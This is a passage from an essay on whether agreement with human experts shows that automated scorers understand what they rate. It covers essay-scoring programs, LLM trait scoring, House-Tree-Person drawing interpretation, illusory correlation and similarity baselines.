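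Later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to a human. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged automated scoring more broadly with the BABEL Generator, a program that produces incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs count. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman reports that these essays could get high scores from several scoring programs. ETS researchers responded with a filter that recognises BABEL essays. Perelman objected that the filter was unnecessary because no student could run the generator during an examination. He had built it to show that a student could put the same features into any essay, and the filter does not change how those features are scored.

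Newer technology did not by itself stop scorers from rewarding padding. Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer built on a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. According to Walsh and Ivan, appending a second copy of each response raised the average score by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan's own scorer gave lower scores when responses were duplicated this way, so some newer systems do resist padding.

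### Cues without training on labels

Most of the systems in this history learned from human scores, so they picked up whatever predicted those scores. A prompted model is not fitted to such scores, but it could have picked up cues from its training text.

Agreement could come from associations between words. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes models that ignore the order of the numbers in an arithmetic operation, as if 7 − 2 and 2 − 7 were the same. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models given unfamiliar symbols relied on meanings they had already learned. A model that rates essays could similarly associate "thus" and "furthermore" with good organisation without following the argument those words are supposed to connect.

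Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report a result that fits the suspicion that agreement can come from surface cues. They asked five models to score essays on separate traits, such as grammar or cohesion. One prompt gave only the traits' names and the scale, and the other added the full scoring rules. On essays scored for six traits, the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa with human raters of 0.32 with the names alone and 0.24 with the rules. If the model were applying the rules, leaving them out should have lowered its agreement with the raters.

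But the pattern is uneven. On a second collection, scored for three traits, all five models agreed better with human raters when given only the trait names. On the six-trait collection, only two of the five did. When the task was to give a single overall score, the full rules improved every model's agreement, raising Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to 0.60. Long instructions covering several traits may be hard to follow. A model that rates cohesion well when given only the word "cohesion" may know what cohesion is, as a teacher would.

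In the HTP, stock interpretations could also produce agreement. A model that has read that a small house means insecurity only has to recognise a small house and repeat the phrase, which a program could do with a lookup table of drawing signs. A model could even write of every person that they long for security but find it hard to open up, and the cosine similarity to the experts' interpretations might still be high.

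A third possibility is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person or an essay influences scores that should be separate. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied this with 140 English essays, nearly all by people learning the language. They asked three models for only an overall score and compared it with human scores for particular traits, including complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. The correlations were strong, and sometimes stronger than when the models scored the trait itself. A high correlation with human scores for logicality therefore doesn't show that a model has assessed the logic.

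Part of the explanation is that the traits really do go together, because good writers tend to do well on most of them. Bannò and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of whether a rater could identify each learner's relative strengths and weaknesses. The models tended to beat a single human rater at finding weaknesses on several traits, but the humans were better at finding strengths. A rater with only an overall impression could not have done this, so the models had some information about the separate traits.

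The form of the request also affects a model's scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Requesting each trait's score separately, rather than all together, halved the halo effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in the models than in trained human raters.

The most direct evidence that prompted models respond to a surface cue comes from the spacewalk explanations. Feser and Tschisgale had an expert rate each explanation's language from 0 to 4, separately from its physics and ignoring spelling. All eleven systems, including the two prompted models, were more likely to score the physics too low when the language was poorer. Each point lost on language multiplied the odds of such an error by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the system, although the link was not statistically significant for all of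 them. Good language did not consistently lead to scores that were too high. The models may have marked down clumsy prose or failed to work out what the pupils meant. In either case, their scores depended partly on the quality of the language, which the experts' scheme excluded.

### Agreement as one requirement among several

Measurement specialists have long treated agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Ramineni, Trapani, Williamson and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, applied ETS's guidelines to more than 750,000 essays. The guidelines require a correlation and a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with human scores, and neither may be more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The imaginary word counter would pass on correlation, since its correlation is 0.72 and the correlation between two humans is 0.81. If its scores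 had the same average and spread as the expert's, it would pass on weighted kappa too.

A word counter would be less likely to meet the guidelines' other requirements. Evaluators must compare what the program measures with what the test is supposed to measure, which would rule it out immediately. They must also check how the scores relate to outside information, such as grades, and whether the program scores some groups of test-takers differently than human raters do.

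Comparisons with other measures of students' ability have given mixed results for e-rater. An early study, *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000), had trained raters grade samples of college writing from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. A single human's score on the test essay correlated with those grades at 0.31, and e-rater's at 0.24. With a later version, Ramineni and colleagues found that e-rater's scores generally correlated better than human scores with other GRE sections, college grades and whether English was the test-taker's best language. This is evidence for e-rater, but it isn't decisive, because fluency probably helps with several of those things too.

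Agreement statistics can also miss large differences between models. Sunkavalli calls the question of agreement "necessary but radically incomplete". All 12 models in Sunkavalli's study had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000.

### When a cue stops working

A defender of automated scoring can reply that using a cue is harmless as long as the cue stays correlated with the construct. A thermometer measures temperature only through the length of a column of liquid, yet it is still accurate. If long, polished essays are usually better, a program that measures length and polish will usually be right.

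This is a good reply where the surface cue is reliably tied to the quality being judged. But the liquid in a thermometer expands by a physical law, whereas writers can learn how they are scored and change their writing to score better. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves many exceptions, such as the pupil who understands sound but writes badly, and the errors fall on the same kinds of people each time.

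Coaching can separate surface cues from the quality of an essay. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that the automated scorer e-rater gave opinion essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The gap was much smaller for other Asian countries, including Taiwan, so the Chinese language could not explain it. The paper suggests that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. That remains a hypothesis, but it fits the smaller gap on essays about a specific argument, where memorised text is harder to use.

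A follow-up, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between E-rater and Humans* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2011), found that test-takers from mainland China wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary but more language errors. Expert raters who reread the most discrepant essays concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length and too little to errors. E-rater still met every criterion for the whole population because essays from mainland China made up only about 4% of the sample.

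The link between length and ability can also fail in a new group that nobody has coached, just as the pneumonia classifier's cues failed on X-rays from new hospitals. In the invented example, if length correlated with ability at only 0.3 in such a group, the word counter's correlation with the expert would drop from 0.72 to 0.27, while two experts who ignored length would still correlate at 0.81.

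Surface cues and quality can also diverge in unusual answers, some of which have become common. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) compared e-rater with human raters on GRE essays written by language models. The essays had almost faultless language but shallow content, and e-rater tended to score them higher than the humans did. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) argues that this is not a flaw in e-rater, because ETS developed it using essays by people, in which better language usually did go with better reasoning. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that e-rater depended on that link between language and reasoning, which language models have now weakened.

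The reply has a more basic problem when applied to the HTP, because it depends on the cue being related to the construct. Few people doubt that good writers tend to have larger vocabularies, but psychologists dispute whether people who draw small houses tend to be insecure.

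## Whether the human experts rely on surface cues themselves

If people who draw small houses are no more insecure than anyone else, an analyst who reads insecurity into a small house is relying on a surface cue herself. Other analysts who learned the same rule will agree with her, and so will a model that learned it from their books. They could all apply the rule consistently to thousands of drawings without learning anything about the people who made them.

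There is a serious risk that experts who rate drawings rely on surface cues themselves, because experiments have shown that people readily see links between drawings and personality in material that contains none. The risk is small for the spacewalk explanations, since the experts can check their scoring scheme against the physics of sound.

### The Chapmans' experiments with drawings

By the 1960s, many studies had failed to confirm the signs that clinicians looked for in the Draw-a-Person test, a relative of the HTP in which people draw human figures, but clinicians kept using the test. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman published an experiment that helps explain why, described in *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015).

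The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which symptoms or traits. Their answers matched closely, with 91% saying that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness and 82% saying that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence.

Next, the Chapmans gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to drawings. The Chapmans assigned them to the drawings at random, so the supposedly suspicious men were no more likely than the others to have drawn unusual eyes.

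Finally, the students said which features had appeared with which symptoms. They reported the same signs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for concerns about manliness. Nobody had taught them these signs, and the drawings they saw contained no link between the signs and the symptoms.

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. People report a link between two things that are unrelated, less closely related than they think, or related in the opposite direction. In an invented example, 20 of 40 drawings are labeled "suspicious". Eight of those have unusual eyes, and so do eight of the other 20. There is no correlation, but a student who remembers the eight "suspicious" drawings with unusual eyes may feel sure there is. Watts and colleagues explain that people tend to count the cases where both things occur and neglect the rest, such as the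 12 "suspicious" drawings with ordinary eyes. The familiar idea that suspicious people are watchful probably makes the matching cases easier to remember.

The evidence that unusual eyes are unrelated to suspiciousness comes from the earlier studies, not from this experiment. A clinician could have dismissed those studies because so many colleagues had independently noticed the same signs. The experiment removes that objection, because the students also reported noticing the signs in material that contained no such pattern.

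Training does not seem to prevent the problem. In 1969 the Chapmans repeated their experiment with the Rorschach, using responses that clinicians took as signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry still classed as a disorder. Students again reported a link between these signs and homosexuality, though the material contained none. In 1976 Dowling and Graham ran a similar experiment with the MMPI, the questionnaire that later served as the external criterion in Pimentel and Meyer's Rorschach study. They paired the names of its scales with descriptions of behaviour so that every pairing was equally common. Undergraduates reported false links for six of the ten behaviours, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine. The graduate students were not experienced clinicians, but their course had not protected them and may even have given them more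 associations to find.

### Handwriting and word association

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, tested the same idea on graphology, the practice of inferring personality from handwriting. They took six claims from two popular handbooks, such as that large writing indicates egotism and small writing modesty. University students copied out a recipe by hand, so that the content would reveal nothing about them. The researchers attached an invented personality profile to each of 40 samples, then asked people who knew nothing about graphology to judge which features of the writing went with which traits.

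In the first experiment the profiles were random, but participants still reported the links that graphologists claim. In the second, the researchers built in nearly perfect correlations of 0.98, which matched the handbooks' predictions for some participants and reversed them for others, so that large writing went with modesty. Even after the researchers allowed for these correlations, participants' judgments leaned towards the graphologists' claims. King and Koehler traced the bias to the words people use for handwriting and for character. "Large" writing suggests a large ego, and a "regular" rhythm suggests a reliable person.

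Earlier research on graphology, summarised by King and Koehler, shows that judges can agree with each other even when their judgements have little validity. Judges' ratings of physical features of handwriting, such as slant, correlate at 0.85 on average. Graphologists' interpretations of what the features mean correlate with each other at 0.42, and untrained people's at 0.30, so a good deal of this agreement requires no training. Even by a generous estimate, such interpretations correlate with people's actual personalities at only 0.12.

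These results weaken the argument that, because Qwen-VL-Plus had not seen the analysts' interpretations, it probably noticed something in the HTP drawings. The Chapmans' students had not seen the clinicians' answers either, but they gave similar ones because they shared a language and a stock of ideas with the clinicians. A language model learns from text that associates staring eyes with suspicion and bare trees with sadness. It could reach the experts' interpretations through the same associations, even if it had never read a manual and the drawings contained no information about the people who made them.

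### What drawings can predict

Illusory correlation explains how experts could agree on meaningless signs, but it doesn't show that the signs in the HTP are meaningless. Testing that requires an external criterion.

Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, reviewed the research on the Rorschach, human figure drawings and the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people tell stories about ambiguous pictures. They assessed individual scores for specific uses rather than projective techniques as a whole. A few Rorschach and storytelling scores had empirical support, but most did not, and the support for figure drawings was even weaker. They wrote that some drawing scores may be moderately good indicators of intelligence or artistic ability but largely or entirely invalid as indicators of mental disorder.

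Beyond these three techniques, they thought two others might have enough support for routine clinical use, though few clinicians used either. One was the Washington University Sentence Completion Test, in which people finish sentences such as "If my mother...". The other was the Rosenzweig Picture Frustration Study, in which people say how they would reply in annoying situations shown in cartoons.

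Lilienfeld and colleagues also combined the results of studies that had used projective techniques to try to detect child sexual abuse. Some scores did better than chance, but independent research teams had replicated almost none of the findings. Published studies also reported much larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had tended not to publish disappointing results.

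Guo and colleagues judged the HTP more favourably in 2023. They combined 30 published studies, with 6,295 participants, that compared drawings by people with and without a mental disorder. The studies recorded 341 different features, but only 50 appeared in at least three studies, and 39 of those 50 predicted mental disorder.

They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding a feature in drawings by people with a disorder divided by the odds of finding it in other people's drawings. In one study they cite, 27 of 32 people with schizophrenia drew a very small house, compared with 11 of 32 people without it. The odds were 27 to 5 and 11 to 21, so the odds ratio was about 10. Across seven studies of very small houses, the combined odds ratio was 4.24.

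These associations are substantial, but they don't confirm the interpretations attached to them. Guo and colleagues take a house without a door as a sign of strong defensiveness, but the odds ratio of 4.52 for missing doors measures an association with having a disorder, not with defensiveness. The conventions can also fit opposite results. Extra detail counts as a sign of anxiety and a lack of detail as a sign of low energy, so a decorated roof and an undecorated drawing both predict disorder. The chimney, whose meaning interpreters dispute, did not significantly predict disorder in either direction. A smoking chimney did predict disorder, with an odds ratio of 2.27 that fell to 1.73 after a correction for missing studies.

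The size of the associations is also uncertain. For 11 of the features, more than 75% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than from chance, so a single combined figure is a poor guide to what to expect in a new group. Guo and colleagues included only published research, where Lilienfeld and colleagues had found inflated effects. Most of the associations remained after the correction for missing studies, but the odds ratio for a shaded or blackened person fell from 4.63 to 1.32, and an association that weak could easily be due to chance.

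Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The House-Tree-Person test is not valid for the prediction of mental health*, came to the opposite conclusion. They reviewed the signs used in earlier HTP research and found no reliable association with the mental health problems studied. They then collected HTP drawings and depression scores from 4,196 Chinese children and adolescents. Because human interpreters might have missed something, they trained deep neural networks on the whole drawings instead of on a list of signs. The networks could process the drawings well enough to recognise houses, trees and people, but they could not distinguish the drawings of depressed participants from the rest.

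If young people's drawings contained strong signs of depression, networks trained on thousands of them should have found some. A better network might still find a weak signal. The result also concerns depression in young people, whereas several of the studies in the 2023 review concerned schizophrenia, which may have a much stronger effect on how someone organises a page. In *Children’s house-tree-person drawings as a window into mental health*, too, none of the statistical models significantly predicted children's psychological symptoms overall, although trauma symptoms were associated with more problematic drawings of a person.

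### Near-perfect accuracy and who made the drawings

Other researchers have reported near-perfect results with the same kind of network. Liu and Ye (2025), in *Feature analysis of depression patients' house-tree-person drawings using convolutional neural networks*, trained one on 1,020 drawings by adults aged 25 to 30, 588 of whom had depression. It distinguished patients from healthy controls with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FBANet*, reported an average accuracy of 97.7% on 1,615 HTP drawings.

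These figures are hard to reconcile with the failure on 4,196 drawings, unless the networks were detecting something other than depression. A network that learns to separate two sets of drawings will use any difference between them, so how researchers recruited the two groups matters more than how many drawings they collected. If patients draw in a hospital and controls in a classroom, with different pencils or amounts of time, the network can do well without detecting anything about mood. The pneumonia classifier did well in a similar way, by recognising hospitals.

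*The Application of Human Figure Drawing as a Supplementary Tool* (Deng, Mu and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the problem can be. Its 113 depressed patients came from a hospital in Nanjing, had an average age of 31 and were 71% female. Its 97 controls were university students with an average age of 18, and 70% of them were male. Eleven features of the drawings differed significantly between the groups. After the researchers accounted for age and gender, only three features predicted depression, each with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.64. A statistical model given only age and gender scored 0.503 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, and adding the drawing features raised this to 0.641. A neural network trained on these drawings might therefore do very well by detecting age and gender rather than depression.

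*Tree‐drawing test characteristics as potential predictors of adolescent depressive disorders* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fruit trees drawn by 48 adolescents with depression and 32 school pupils. The two groups were similar in age and gender. A formula using three features (shading, excessive detail and disorganised lines in the crown) distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.90. But the patients drew alone in a quiet therapy room and the pupils drew together in a school counselling office, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the drawings. They also tested the formula on the same 80 people they had used to build it, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Two raters agreed closely on which features each tree had, with kappas above 0.86, which is good evidence that the features were present but not that depression caused them.

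Liu and Ye's abstract doesn't describe recruitment, but one result is suspicious regardless. Their network separated moderate from severe depression with an AUC of 1.00. The labels came from the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates a patient's symptoms. "Moderate" and "severe" are neighbouring ranges of one score, so a patient just above the cut-off should draw much like one just below it. Clinicians' ratings also contain some error. A network that separates the two groups almost perfectly is probably using another difference between them, such as where or when they drew.

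Even a model without these problems would look more accurate in such studies than in ordinary use. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that researchers often compare groups of about equal size, although most conditions clinicians want to detect affect far fewer than half of people. Lu and colleagues' formula correctly flagged 42 of the 48 patients and wrongly flagged 7 of the 32 controls. At the same rates, in a school of 1,000 pupils where 50 are depressed, it would correctly flag about 44 pupils and wrongly flag about 208, so only around one flagged pupil in six would be depressed.

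### Defenders' replies and the tree drawings of 2026

Defenders of drawing tests often point to the weaknesses of questionnaires. Guo and colleagues note that people can hide their symptoms by choosing favourable answers and that some patients lack a clear view of their own state. If drawings reveal what questionnaires miss, a weak correlation with questionnaire scores doesn't necessarily count against them, but defenders then need a different external criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. It is also unclear whether drawings are hard to fake. King and Koehler cite an experiment in which people knew how to change their handwriting to seem more methodical or original. If untrained people can interpret a sign in a drawing, they can probably also produce it.

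Deng and colleagues argue instead that interpreters should consider the drawing as a whole because single features discriminate so poorly. But Lin and colleagues' networks processed whole drawings and still failed. A defender of the test could answer that the full HTP includes a conversation about the drawings, which neither those networks nor Qwen-VL-Plus had. The useful information may well come from that conversation, but then the drawing might be little more than a way to start it.

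Many researchers now claim only that drawings are a useful supplement. *Projective in Time*, a review of projective techniques, describes the HTP's validity as debated but covers studies that support using it to screen young people for depression. In *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children*, Koli and Jely (2026) cited the negative evidence as a reason to give drawings only a fifth of the weight in a system that also uses questionnaires, children's written accounts and facial expressions. They tested the system only on invented cases, so their results don't show whether drawings deserve that much weight. A useful supplement must add to the information clinicians already have, but Lilienfeld and colleagues found that projective scores, with a few exceptions, had not consistently done so.

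The newest evidence in favour of drawings comes from *Tree Imagery in Drawing Tests for Screening Mental Disorders* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which combined 42 studies with 8,552 participants and found that 24 of 45 features predicted disorder. The odds ratio was 3.93 for very small trees and 7.07 for simplified drawings. The team was more cautious about what the features mean than it was in 2023, and said it wanted to avoid overgeneralising psychodynamic interpretations. Some associations were also weaker than before. The odds ratio for roots fell from 4.35 in the earlier review to 2.23, and truncated trees and broken branches no longer predicted disorder significantly after a correction for missing studies.

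The studies do not always agree on how depression affects drawings. Lu and colleagues found excessive detail in 65% of the depressed adolescents' trees and 13% of the controls', and attributed it to depressed people's tendency to dwell on negative experiences. Deng and colleagues found that depressed people drew clothes in less detail, and attributed this to their lack of energy. Both findings could be correct, since one study used drawings of trees and the other drawings of people. But if researchers can explain both more detail and less detail by depression, neither finding is much evidence for the explanation given.

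If drawings reflect a person's current state, they should change when the person recovers. In *Research on the application of tree drawing projection tests*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 118 hospital patients with depression, 114 patients whose depression scores had more than halved by discharge, and 118 healthy people from the community. The depressed patients drew much smaller trees. The recovered patients' trees did not differ significantly from the healthy group's on any of 14 measurements.

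This would be the best evidence that drawings track depression, if the figures were reliable. The recovered group included 44 men and the depressed group only 40, so the groups were not simply the same patients at two points in time. Comparing the results with those in *Computer-based tree drawing test in adolescents and adults with depression* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reveals a more serious problem. The table gives the average areas in square centimetres.

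| Study and group | Crown | Trunk | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, depressed | 46.87 | 8.73 | 57.62 |
| Liu and colleagues, recovered | 83.38 | 16.47 | 103.58 |
| Liu and colleagues, healthy | 90.84 | 19.38 | 114.53 |
| Jin and colleagues, depressed adults | 45.18 | 8.87 | 56.71 |
| Jin and colleagues, healthy | 90.84 | 19.38 | 114.53 |

The averages for the healthy groups are identical to two decimal places, although one study had 118 healthy participants and the other had 59, recruited in different places and years. Coincidence is practically impossible. The papers share two authors, and one table may contain the other study's figures by mistake. Some of Liu and colleagues' statistics also conflict with each other. The paper reports no significant difference in root area, although the healthy group's roots covered more than twice the area of the depressed group's,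 with little spread in either group. Until someone explains these figures, the two studies can't count as independent support for each other.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether tree size was correlated with the severity of depression. The correlations with depression scores were between –0.15 and –0.29, so even the strongest accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The patients were taking antidepressants when they drew, which might also have affected their drawings. Jin and colleagues conclude that the test cannot be used on its own for diagnosis.

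### The interpretive convention and the person's state

A model that interprets drawings could understand the interpretive convention, meaning the rules by which a school of interpretation infers insecurity from a drawing of a small house, or it could understand the state of the person who drew the house. Agreement with experts is evidence only of the first, as a little algebra shows.

Let $C$ be the reading that the convention prescribes for a drawing and $S$ the person's actual state. The expert's reading $E$ and the model's reading $M$ each follow the convention with some error. With every variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

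$$E = aC + e, \qquad M = bC + m,$$

where the errors $e$ and $m$ are unrelated to each other, to the convention and to the person's state. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $C$ and $S$, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(E,M) = ab, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(M,S) = b\rho.$$

Agreement between the model and the expert depends only on how closely each follows the convention, not on $\rho$, the link between the convention and the person. If $\rho$ is zero, the model and the expert can still agree at 0.9 while neither detects anything about the person.

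The figures for graphology give a rough example. If two graphologists follow a shared convention equally well and agree at 0.42, each must correlate with the convention at $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65. Their interpretations correlate with personality at 0.12, so $\rho$ is about 0.12/0.65, or 0.19. A model that applied the convention perfectly would agree with a graphologist at 0.65, so by the usual standard it would look better than an expert, but it would correlate with personality at only 0.19.

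Wen and colleagues' similarity scores are at most evidence about the convention. A model that had learned a school's convention could be useful for studying the school or teaching its methods. How much its readings reveal about the test-taker depends on $\rho$, which varies from test to test. A model that rates depression from a recorded interview works from patients' own accounts of their symptoms, so the rating rules are much more closely tied to the patient's state than a rule about chimneys is.

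A model could also learn to detect depression without learning the analysts' rules. If drawings do contain some real information about depression, a model trained on diagnoses instead of analysts' interpretations might find signs that no school recognises. Its readings would then differ from the analysts', and a study that scored models on agreement with the analysts would rank it below a model that had only learned their rules.

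## How much agreement remains after simple baselines are subtracted

Some agreement with experts requires no understanding of the case. A rater who calls every child healthy, for example, will be right about most children. A baseline is the score such an uninformed rater gets. Only agreement above the baseline can be evidence that a model has understood something.

Unlike kappa, cosine similarity does not subtract a baseline for chance, and Wen and colleagues report no baseline to compare their average of about 0.75 with.

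### What a cosine of 0.75 means

Trained embedding models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a clearly positive cosine (Tacheny, 2026, *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*). If a model spread its vectors evenly in all directions, the cosine between two unrelated texts would be close to 0. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports cosines of 0.4 to 0.7 for unrelated content in one widely used family of models.

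Tacheny compared six embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another. One model gave 83% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, though people rated only 25% of them that similar. Wen and colleagues' finding that more than 82% of drawings scored above 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how their embedding model, Doubao-embedding-vision, scores unrelated HTP interpretations. Tacheny did not test that model.

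Texts of the same kind resemble each other even when their content differs. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, measured this for fiction with another embedding model. Novels in the same genre had an average cosine similarity of about 0.60 to 0.65. Opening chapters that GPT-5 wrote from a single bare prompt averaged 0.66 to 0.68 with each other, and chapters written from the same invented author biography averaged 0.71. HTP interpretations probably have even more in common than novels do.

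But Wilkens also found that the chapters from bare prompts had an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.53 with human novels of the same genre. Models and people write differently, and this could lower the baseline for Wen and colleagues' comparison too. Without measuring that baseline, we can't tell whether their 0.75 is barely or far above it.

### The shuffled-pair baseline

A shuffled-pair baseline compares the model's interpretation of one drawing with the expert's interpretation of a different one. If $\mathbf{m}_i$ is the vector for the model's interpretation of drawing $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the vector for the expert's interpretation of drawing $j$, the baseline is

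$$B = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{m}_i, \mathbf{e}_j).$$

With 307 drawings, this is an average over 93,942 mismatched pairs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the matched pairs average 0.75 and the shuffled pairs 0.72. The model would then average 0.72 even when its interpretations were of other clients' drawings, and only 0.03 of its score would depend on having the right drawing. That gap would be small, though probably not due to chance. Individual similarities in Wen and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.058, so an average over 307 drawings has a standard error of about 0.003.

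To judge how large the remaining agreement is, we also need an upper reference point, such as how closely two analysts agree when they interpret the same drawing. If two analysts scored 0.80 (also an invented figure), the model's 0.75 would be 0.03 above the shuffled-pair baseline of 0.72, or about 38% of the gap between the baseline and a second analyst. If the baseline were 0.50 instead, the same 0.75 would cover 83% of the gap.

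The shuffling should stay within one analyst's drawings. If one analyst mostly sees children and another mostly sees office workers, a model that detects only that a child made the drawing will match the first analyst's texts better than the second's. Shuffling across analysts would make this look like insight into the individual drawing.

Even a large gap could come from shared topics, such as a swing that both texts mention but interpret differently. Researchers could reduce this problem by calculating the similarity only after removing sentences that merely describe the drawing.

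Some systems pass a shuffled-pair test easily. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals. They extracted the separate points in each review and counted how many matched points made by the human reviewers. About 31% of GPT-4's points overlapped with those of an individual reviewer, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. When they swapped GPT-4's reviews between papers from the same journal and category, the overlap fell to 0.4%. The same swap reduced the overlap from 39% to 4% on papers from a machine-learning conference.

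GPT-4's feedback was therefore specific to each paper, which the researchers could not have known from the 31% alone. But GPT-4 was about seven times as likely as the humans to comment on a paper's implications and about one-eleventh as likely to comment on its novelty. The method would suit the HTP well, because matching separate claims ("the client feels insecure at home") gives a baseline much closer to zero than measuring the cosine similarity between two pages of prose.

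### Finding the right text among 307

A matching test based on the same similarities is more demanding. For each drawing, researchers rank all 307 expert interpretations by their similarity to the model's interpretation and check where the expert interpretation of that drawing falls. If the model's texts had nothing to do with the drawings, the correct interpretation would rank first about once in 307 attempts, and its average rank would be 154.

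The right expert text can have a high similarity score and still rank poorly. In an invented example, it scores 0.75, and the scores of the other 306 texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 27% of the wrong texts would then score above 0.75, so the right one would rank about 85th. If the wrong texts averaged 0.55 instead, the right one would nearly always come first.

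*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) uses an easier version with one right text and one wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time. The right text that ranked 85th would rank above the wrong one in about 73% of these pairs. Studies should therefore report how many texts the model chose from.

Matching depends only on the order of the similarities, so it avoids the problem that a similarity of 0.8 means different things in different embedding models. Tacheny's six models ordered sentence pairs almost equally well by human standards. But any two of them disagreed in 8 to 15% of comparisons about which of two pairs was more similar, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with a second embedding model. Researchers should also check for expert texts so general that they resemble everything, because these can repeatedly outrank the right text.

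Psychologists used matching on people long before embedding models existed. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer noted that matching studies had found fairly high validity for trained clinicians' inferences from projective tests, but had not supported the claims of graphologists who used non-standard methods. Forer had good reason to prefer matching to asking clients whether a description was accurate.

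### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment with 39 psychology students. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ideal person, which Forer interpreted much like a projective test. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. They rated from 0 to 5 how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and marked each of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain.

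All the sketches were identical, and most of the statements came from an astrology book Forer had found at a newsstand. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave a 4 or a 5. The students accepted about ten of the statements on average. One statement described the student as self-controlled on the outside but worried and insecure inside, and 35 students marked it true. *Influencing Factors and Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in MBTI Personality Tests* reports the same effect, under its other common name, among 79 college students in connection with the MBTI.

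Forer compared such statements to saying that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so can't distinguish one from another. The students correctly recognised themselves in the statements but were wrong to treat this as evidence for the test. Even the most critical student, who accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, rated the test itself 4.

An HTP interpretation that mentions hidden insecurity will therefore seem accurate to most clients. It will also agree with most analysts' interpretations if analysts often mention insecurity. The same caution applies to the ratings of PsyDraw, the earlier HTP system, because psychology teachers rated its reports on their own pupils. If some teachers had unknowingly received reports on the wrong pupils, those ratings would have provided a baseline.

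In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, their larger system concluded from a doctoral student's drawing that she struggled to start tasks, but it also cited surveys in which most doctoral students reported the same difficulty. Anyone who knew her occupation and those surveys could have said the same without the drawing. A useful baseline would be a report that the system writes from the person's age, sex and occupation alone.

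*RadMatch* (2026) compares computer-written radiology reports with an equivalent of Forer's sketch, a fixed text that describes a normal scan whatever the real scan shows. On 362 chest scans, the fixed text scored 0.52 on a measure of shared wording with the radiologists' reports, while a model called CT-CHAT scored 0.16. CT-CHAT also did worse on the study's measure of errors, scoring 2.63 against the fixed text's 2.39. The fixed text missed every abnormality, but CT-CHAT missed nearly all of them too and reported others that were not there.

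A shared format can also raise text similarity. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) found that text agreement could rank systems in the opposite order from the number of a scan's findings they recovered. Agreement depended partly on whether a system used the reference report's template, with the same kind of opening and the same stock statements about what was normal. A shared format might also explain part of Qwen-VL-Plus's closer match with Wang Long.

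### Accuracy when few people have the condition

When experts sort people into categories, the simplest baseline is to give everyone the most common label. *Reasoning Like Experts*, presented in October 2025, shows how much this baseline can matter. It describes PICK, a system that classifies HTP drawings as showing a positive or negative mental state.

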